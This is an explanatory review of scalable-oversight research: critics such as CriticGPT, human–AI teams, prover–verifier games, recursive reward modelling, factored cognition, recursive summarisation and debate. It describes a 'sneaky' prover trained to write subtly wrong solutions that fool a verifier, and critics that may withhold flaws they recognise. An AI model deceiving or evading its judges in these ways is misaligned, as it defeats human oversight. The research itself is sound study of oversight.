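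The most troubling result is that people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Two biases could contribute to this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and give too little weight to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to confirmation bias, because people seem to have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

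People's explanations fit this account. One person found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. That inference is sound only if the search would probably have turned up any contradiction that existed. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

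*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes this condition precise. In its theory, a check counts as evidence for a claim only if it has a known minimum chance of failing when the claim is false, whatever the model replies. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the schedule must meet 20 requirements. If it violates one, checking a single requirement at random exposes the error with probability 1/20, and checking ten different ones at random exposes it with probability 1/2. Passing such checks therefore justifies a definite amount of confidence in the claim. Asking the model to clarify its answer can help the person choose what to check, but it doesn't justify such confidence by itself. The theory has not yet been tested with people, and nobody knows how likely an hour of reading about evidence law is to expose a false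 claim.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested only simple forms of help on two-option questions, and many of GPT-4's research questions were poor. Some participants may not have tried very hard, and expert judges might have shown less confirmation bias. The results do support using open consultancy as a baseline.

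### When a person improves on the model

Research on human–AI teams in other fields has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

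When people were better than the AI at a task, the team of both beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identifying birds scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, judges are worst at deciding this when the AI is stronger than they are, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

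Few of these studies let people learn how reliable the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. AI explanations were associated with losses where people got no such feedback (g = −0.31) and tended to be associated with gains where they did (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast.

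Results with more recent chat models also depend on whether the person or the model is stronger. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people discuss 396 MMLU questions with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People working with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44 percent of the questions and worse on 39 percent. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15 percent and worse on 57 percent.

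Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right when it received the full text but that people got wrong after talking with it. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, so poor judgement was not the main reason for the errors. Often the person had asked a related but different question or left out a necessary detail. Some of the loss of accuracy in such experiments therefore comes from people's difficulty in getting the answer out of the model, which a judge reviewing a finished answer would not face.

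People can improve a stronger model's accuracy by handling only the cases where it is weak. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and online workers check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual workers 75.1 percent. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the agreement between runs. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI's 60.5 percent. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

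Workers' accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when they also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict. When they saw the verdict and the AI's reasoning, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. In a later round, when the pool of workers had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

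This division of labour also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and more than half were on sentences where the researchers did not use a person's verdict because the AI's confidence was too high.

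## Helping the judge with critiques and with readable solutions

People who question a model have to work out for themselves where its answer might be wrong. A critic is a model that does this for them by looking for flaws in another model's answer and reporting them to the judge. Researchers have also tried training the answering model to write solutions that are easier to check.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

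*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. A user wanted a function that opens files only inside the directory /safedir, and ChatGPT's program tested whether the file's path started with that name. The critic objected that users could get around the test by giving another directory a similar name. A reviewer might never think of this, but checking it takes seconds, because a path that starts with /safedir2 also starts with /safedir.

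Critiques help because one serious flaw makes an answer wrong, so a judge who confirms the flaw doesn't need to check the rest. No equally short remark can show that an answer is right, and when a critic finds no flaws, that is reassuring only if it rarely misses them.

Even weak models can often tell whether an answer is wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on other answers matched those of a far stronger model 95.3 percent of the time. The second figure measures overall agreement, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 Turbo found fault with correct answers.

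False criticisms don't have the same advantage. To dismiss one, the judge has to establish that the disputed step is correct, which can take as much knowledge as solving the problem. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A judge who can't tell them apart can only ignore the critic or trust it, and trusting it leaves the supervision to the critic.

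### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of critics with human judges. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one story, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and at the end thanks "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

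The researchers trained a single model on both summaries and critiques written by humans. People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with the passage available and no time limit. In half the cases they also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

With this help, people found about 50 percent more flaws. They criticised 78 percent of the model's own summaries, up from 54 percent without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but people also found more of the serious ones.

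These figures could mean that people accepted whatever the model suggested, since they edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted. Saunders and colleagues therefore also used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. The writers recorded the flaw and later judged whether the critiques were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
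| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

So the help led people to real flaws. But the total number of critiques rose while the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid critiques must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

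The task was also fairly easy. People needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and they could check any critique against the passage, which a judge facing a very capable system often couldn't do. The critic had only learned to imitate human critiques. Training it to persuade the judge would have rewarded a convincing false criticism as much as a true one.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not explain

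Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their models reported all the flaws they could recognise, by comparing a model's ability to generate answers, recognise flawed ones and explain the flaws.

The researchers measured generation by the average quality of the model's answers. For recognition, the model wrote two answers to the same question and chose the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For explanation, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious critique. If the critiques conveyed everything the model could detect, the answers chosen this way should be at least as good as those chosen by recognition.

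Choosing answers by recognition worked better than choosing them by explanation on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, but worse on addition and on sets of reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models grew, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques. People had screened out the invalid critiques, which slightly favoured explanation, so the gap on summaries is harder to dismiss.

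This gap matters because the judge sees only the critique. Suppose a model can detect that a summary reverses the meaning of a passage, but its critique mentions only the summary's length. The judge then has no reason to reject the summary, and training may reward an error that the model could have reported. Developers could give the judge the model's estimated probability that the answer is flawed, but a number alone gives the judge nothing to check.

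A gap can exist even if the model isn't hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the style of a person who often writes poor summaries, and rate a summary lower without finding a specific flaw in it. A model may also detect flaws that it can't put into words, in which case more training in writing critiques might never close the gap.

To test whether critics name the right flaw, researchers need answers in which experts have marked the errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. They tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the first error.

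Human experts show a similar difference:

| Material | Experts correctly judged whether it was flawed (%) | Experts named the marked flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to medical questions | 57.7 | 34.4 |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 89.5 | 58.7 |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | 92.3 | 86.7 |

The right-hand column probably understates the experts' ability, since two experts can describe different flaws in the same text and both be right. In the medical row, the clinician accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 56 percent of the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Most of the models they tested did better than the clinician.

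A critic can also correctly reject an answer for a bad reason. In the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote an argument for the correct verdict on each of 648 programs, and reviewers found problems in 323 of these arguments. Experiments that score only the judge's final verdict would count such an argument as a success. Recchia and colleagues worry that judges who reject wrong answers for bad reasons may be relying on rules of thumb that fail on harder problems.

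### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on material closer to real training work. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Natural errors made poor training data, because many programs had no serious bug and raters often disagreed about which critique was better. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe them. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention.

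The tests used both inserted and natural bugs. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder to find, but they differed from a model's usual mistakes. The natural bugs were real ChatGPT errors that people had already caught, so they didn't include the errors that people miss.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on programs with inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

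The weakness of the model's critiques was false criticism. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

score from the reward model + λ × number of passages criticised

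A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting.

Human reviewers working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed the most. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. They seldom added their own. At a given rate of false claims, these teams caught more bugs than the model alone did at any setting. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60 percent of the time.

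How much false criticism matters depends on how common real flaws are. Let p be the share of answers with a serious flaw, h the chance that the critic reports such a flaw, and f the chance that it alleges one in a sound answer. The share of accused answers that are really flawed is then

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of flawed answers and 30 percent of sound ones. If 20 percent of answers are flawed, 40 percent of the critic's flags are correct. If the answering model improves until only 5 percent are flawed, 12 percent of the flags are correct, even though the critic is no worse. A judge who believed every flag would then reject about seven sound answers for every flawed one.

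In training, such rejections usually do less damage than accepting bad answers. But if a critic keeps making the same false complaint, the policy may learn to avoid something that was never a fault. McAleese and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test whether a model trained on assisted judgements writes better programs. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve training.

They also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not programs. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24 percent of these cases, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates how much reading a critique helps,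 because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. The comparison is better evidence that critics can direct people to the answers most worth rechecking.

Since 2024, model critics have become part of routine software development. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems now produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI uses its reviewer to check every proposed change to its own code, and that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions to the reviewer are positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines.

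ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that OpenAI let its code reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, so that developers would keep trusting it. Developers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. They therefore found many comments worth acting on, but the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed or whether every change was needed. The same model family also writes code, so the reviewer may overlook some of the same problems as the model that wrote it.

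Developers were less positive about AI reviewers built on weaker models. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers agreed that the tool saved them time. Others complained of factual errors or comments on irrelevant parts of the code.

Another risk, which Trębacz raises, is that developers stop checking the critic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation with an answer may always defer to the AI. The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues support this concern, because the AI's verdict and reasoning misled workers when the AI was wrong. These experiments tested explanations of a verdict rather than critiques, but they suggest that a critic should direct the judge to something they can check, and not just argue for a conclusion.

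### Solutions written to be checked

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a weaker judge could check, rather than adding a critic that leaves the answer unchanged. They first showed that ordinary training can make solutions harder to read. A model rewarded only for correct answers to school maths problems got more of them right, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing later became largely unintelligible.

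People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as this training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the more optimised model's solutions as on the less optimised model's. The reward in this case depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether people could follow the solution, so the model had no incentive to mislead anyone.

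To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small judge model, the verifier. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and to reject any wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Training went through several rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
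2. Instructions tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The prover's reward depended on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. If v was positive, the reward was v when the solution suited the prover's role and −v when it didn't. Any solution with a below-average score earned −1, even if it suited the role.

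This last rule made being convincing more important than playing the role, and Kirchner and colleagues found that it helped. When another reward put the role first, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake was to give 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate 100 dollars instead of 75.

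In the main human test, 75 people judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the trained model solved many more problems. According to OpenAI, the game kept about half of the performance gain from training on correctness alone. The rest was lost in making the solutions readable, though Kirchner and colleagues think developers might avoid some of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation.

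Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot study with only 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain part of the fall.

The method also needs known answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover. One version rewarded the prover using only the verifier's score, as RLHF rewards a policy using a reward model's score. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. That result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it doesn't settle whether the prover needs a reward for correctness.

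The size of the gap between the models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive phrases about defining "useful concepts". Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all.

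## Breaking a task into parts that people can judge

Some answers are too long or too technical for a person to check, even with a critic's help or a clearly written solution. Researchers have therefore tried dividing the checking so that each person judges a piece small enough to understand.

### Assistants that help train the next system

In recursive reward modelling, people train a series of AI systems, and each system helps them evaluate the next. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the following procedure:

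1. People use RLHF to train a first system, A₁, on a task they can evaluate unaided.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate a harder task, for example by summarising material or solving a small problem they hand over. These assisted judgements train a new reward model, which in turn trains a second system, A₂.
3. A₂ helps people evaluate the outputs of A₃, and so on.

Suppose developers want to train a model to write fantasy novels. To reward it, a person would have to read every novel in full. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can also judge an assistant that does them. The developers would train the assistants first, then use their reports to rate the novels. A critic that people have trained to find flaws is one such assistant, with only one level of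 assistance.

The central assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a class of problems in computer science. For example, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues argue that it holds again if the judge also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. But the experiments in which people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers suggest that explanations aren't always easy enough for people to evaluate.

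The recursion also requires that helping to evaluate a task be simpler and narrower than doing the task. Otherwise the assistants are as hard to supervise as the system they help evaluate. The parts must also cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel's plot is copied from another book, for instance, nothing discourages the novelist model from copying.

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate. A₁'s mistakes distort the judgements that train A₂, and A₂'s mistakes distort the training of A₃. If training can keep these errors within bounds, the case for the method resembles a proof by induction, because people can supervise the first system and each well-trained system lets them supervise the next. But people do a smaller share of the evaluation at each successive level, so they depend increasingly on the systems below.

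### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the final answer of this team directly. The improved model lets the team answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The team can be inefficient as long as it does a little better than one copy of the model alone. Recursive reward modelling differs in that the person and the assistants score the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate.

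Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of up to 64 items many times. If σ(x) is the position that one shuffle gives to the item at position x, a question about 12 shuffles splits in two:

σ¹²(x) = σ⁶(σ⁶(x))

The model finds where six shuffles take the item, and then where six more take it from there. Each question about six shuffles splits into questions about three, and so on down to single shuffles, which the system can look up.

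A hand-written program replaced the person. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so they didn't have to call the program for every question. The second model then produced the training data. The main model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Learning to split the questions took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

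So the cycle can work without an answer key if the system can learn from correct examples of how to split the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Even in the toy problems, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was one level down, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below.

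### People who see only one piece

Ought, a research organisation, tested the idea with people playing every role. Its hypothesis, known as factored cognition, was that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces that someone can work on without seeing the whole.

The first trials were slow and solved few problems. Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The questions were split into pieces, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups solved only a few. In a separate trial, programmers took turns at maths and programming puzzles, working for ten minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four.

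It may still be possible to divide these tasks despite the failures. Some of the programmers could not have solved the puzzles alone, and some introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Ought considered the trials exploratory and expected that people could learn to solve the reading questions reliably with more time and practice.

Ought then had participants evaluate experts' work instead of solving the problem themselves. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who can read at most 650 characters but has to supervise experts who have read a whole text. In the trial Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

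The experiment used 24 true claims and 25 false ones, each supported by a tree of arguments. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. In a debate, the judge usually sees the whole exchange, which follows a single path through such a tree.

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
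|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 24 | 0 of 25 | 55 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 24 | 2 of 25 | 65 |
| Each step of the claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought also chose the cut-offs for each row of the table after seeing the data, which makes the method look better than it is. Three other sets of cut-offs for the full arguments gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 percent. The results don't show that adding subclaims helped.

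Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem when every step has to pass. If judges pass each sound step 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, they will accept a true claim with four steps 66 percent of the time, and one with 20 steps only 12 percent of the time. Dividing an argument into more steps therefore helps only if judgements of each step become reliable enough to offset the added steps.

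Judges also accepted bad steps. Ought examined nine false claims that passed at one setting and found that in eight, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they could not point out the gap.

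Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. This information was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation, so a judge who saw only the quotations had good reason to accept the claim.

Ought hoped that larger trees and written rebuttals would improve the results, and that judges would eventually spot-check experts' arguments about whole collections of books. Later posts by Ought are about forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant.

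### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) went further by training a model on people's judgements of parts of a task. They trained it to summarise whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words.

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until a single summary covered the book. A typical book had about 200 passages, about 20 summaries at the next level, and two more levels above that. At each step the model also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

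People gave feedback in the same way at every level. They wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries by the model to provide feedback for RLHF. The judges had not read the books. Wu and colleagues told them to compare each summary only with its direct input, which was a passage of the book at the lowest level and a series of shorter summaries at higher levels.

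Breaking the task into parts saved judges a lot of time. A judge needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage and one and a half minutes to compare two summaries of it. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary of it took over an hour more.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it could not have seen in training. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but they were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and mixed up the characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

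Ratings of whole-book summaries were also significantly lower than ratings of the individual steps at any level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. A mistake about one passage carries into the higher-level summary, and the judge at that level can't see the passage.

Training at the higher levels was difficult. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that joined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not determine why. One possible cause is that judges agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries. If so, their feedback would be least reliable near the top of the tree, where they are furthest from the book's text.

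### An error that every judge approves

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage doesn't. The model's summary described a request for "her hand in marriage". Suppose that this summary goes up the tree and each judge does exactly what the instructions require:

- The first judge reads the passage and finds that the summary fits it. Asking for someone's hand usually means proposing marriage.
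- The second judge reads a dozen summaries, one of which reports a proposal. A proposal is an important event, so the judge prefers a summary that includes it to one that leaves it out.
- The final judge sees a proposal in the material for the whole book and, for the same reason, prefers a book summary that mentions it.

The book summary now contains a proposal that never happened, although every judge was right about the text in front of them. More careful judges at the upper levels would not help, because the text they read shows no sign of the error. At the lowest level, an unusually careful judge might notice the ambiguity and prefer a summary that marked it as uncertain, but even that judge couldn't tell what the request was.

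Omissions can arise in the same way. If a novel shows two people falling in love through small gestures spread over 30 chapters, each gesture may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. Leaving each one out is then the right choice, but the summary of the book omits the love story.

Judges could catch some of these errors if they had access to the original. Wu and colleagues would have preferred people to rate each summary against the whole passage of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as a guide and consulting the text when needed. They chose the simpler version because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the fuller version would have been harder for the judges. A judge with the book could look up the supposed proposal, but would first need some reason to doubt it.

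### Critiques of critiques

Another approach keeps the problem whole and adds rounds of judgement. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives their own answer. At the second level, a person also reads two of these comparisons. At the third level, a person reads all of this and two second-level judgements.

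The 32 participants were university graduates who worked on multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. On high-school maths, people answering alone got 66 percent right. Accuracy rose to 83 percent at the first level, 91 percent at the second and 94 percent at the third. On English reading questions, accuracy rose from 49 percent for people answering alone to 58, 61 and 67 percent at the three levels.

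However, judges at higher levels draw on more people's work. A third-level judgement takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote of seven people on the maths questions would have scored 86 percent. Pooling more people's answers could therefore account for about 20 of the 27 points gained. Across five tasks, second-level judges did only 0 to 4 points better than a vote among first-level judges that took similar effort. With 64 questions per task, 4 points is fewer than three questions, so this is weak evidence that judging critiques has an advantage over pooling answers.

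The researchers then had AI models write everything except the final judgement. They used the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and chose harder maths and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did.

| Task and model | Person alone (%) | Judging answers (%) | Judging critiques (%) | Judging critiques of critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
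| Maths, 72 billion | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7 billion | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72 billion | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

The extra level made people less accurate in three of the four cases. Much of their improvement over working alone also came from the models being better at the questions. A more useful measure is how far people's accuracy exceeded the average accuracy of the AI outputs they judged. This margin averaged about 5 points for answers, 5 for critiques and 2 for critiques of critiques across the four cases. People therefore added something, but there is no sign that they added more at higher levels.

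The test also left out questions that the model always got wrong, so the judge never faced a question where every answer was wrong. An experiment using only AI models suggests that this matters. When both inputs were wrong, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters found the right answer only 1 to 2 percent of the time, at every level. When both were right, it almost always agreed with them, and when they disagreed, it was right just over half the time. More rounds of critique help little if each round mostly repeats what the previous ones agreed on. People might do better than this model, but the study didn't test them on such questions. Wen, Lou and colleagues also didn't train a model on the final judgements. Such training might have taught it to write critiques that mislead people.

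### How much of the scheme has been tried with people

None of these experiments ran the full recursive reward modelling procedure with human judges. The book experiment came closest, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a form of the method. People trained a model with their judgements at several levels, and the model's earlier work made the later judgements possible. But a fixed program chose the parts, every level involved the same kind of task, and people read the lower-level summaries in place of the book instead of using them to help judge against the book.

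The CriticGPT experiments covered a different part. People trained an assistant to find bugs and then used it to evaluate programs, but the researchers didn't train another model on those assisted judgements. A fuller test would train that second model and use it to help people evaluate an even harder task. This could show whether errors grow from one trained system to the next when judges can still consult the original material.

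## The debate game and its first trials

Ought's judges had to approve every step of an argument because they could not tell which step was wrong. In debate, two models look for weak steps in each other's arguments, and the judge only has to settle the point on which they still disagree.

### The rules and the central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. The game goes as follows:

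1. Two models, ideally copies of the same one, see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the models can't profit by cooperating.

Developers train the model by repeating the game and reinforcing whatever wins. Afterwards, they can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because the model has learned to open with answers it can defend.

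The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis and expect that it may hold for some questions and judges but not others. In their game, the models choose what to argue for. Experimenters usually assign one side the wrong answer instead, to see whether honest debaters beat liars. If honest debaters beat every liar, a model trained to win should learn to be honest.

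### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

The full case for Alaska or Bali would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and much else. The judge can ignore all of this, because a debater with a better objection than the passport would have used it. If every statement could take ten forms, there would be a million possible debates of six statements. The judge reads only one, which is good evidence about the rest only if both debaters make their best move each time. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because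 the switch concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

The board game Go is similar. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can count the score after two such programs finish the game.

A debater loses if the opponent refutes any one of their points, even if the others were convincing. This way of judging may feel unnatural to people. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who found one point moving might still believe it after the opponent showed that another was misleading.

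### What a limited judge could decide in theory

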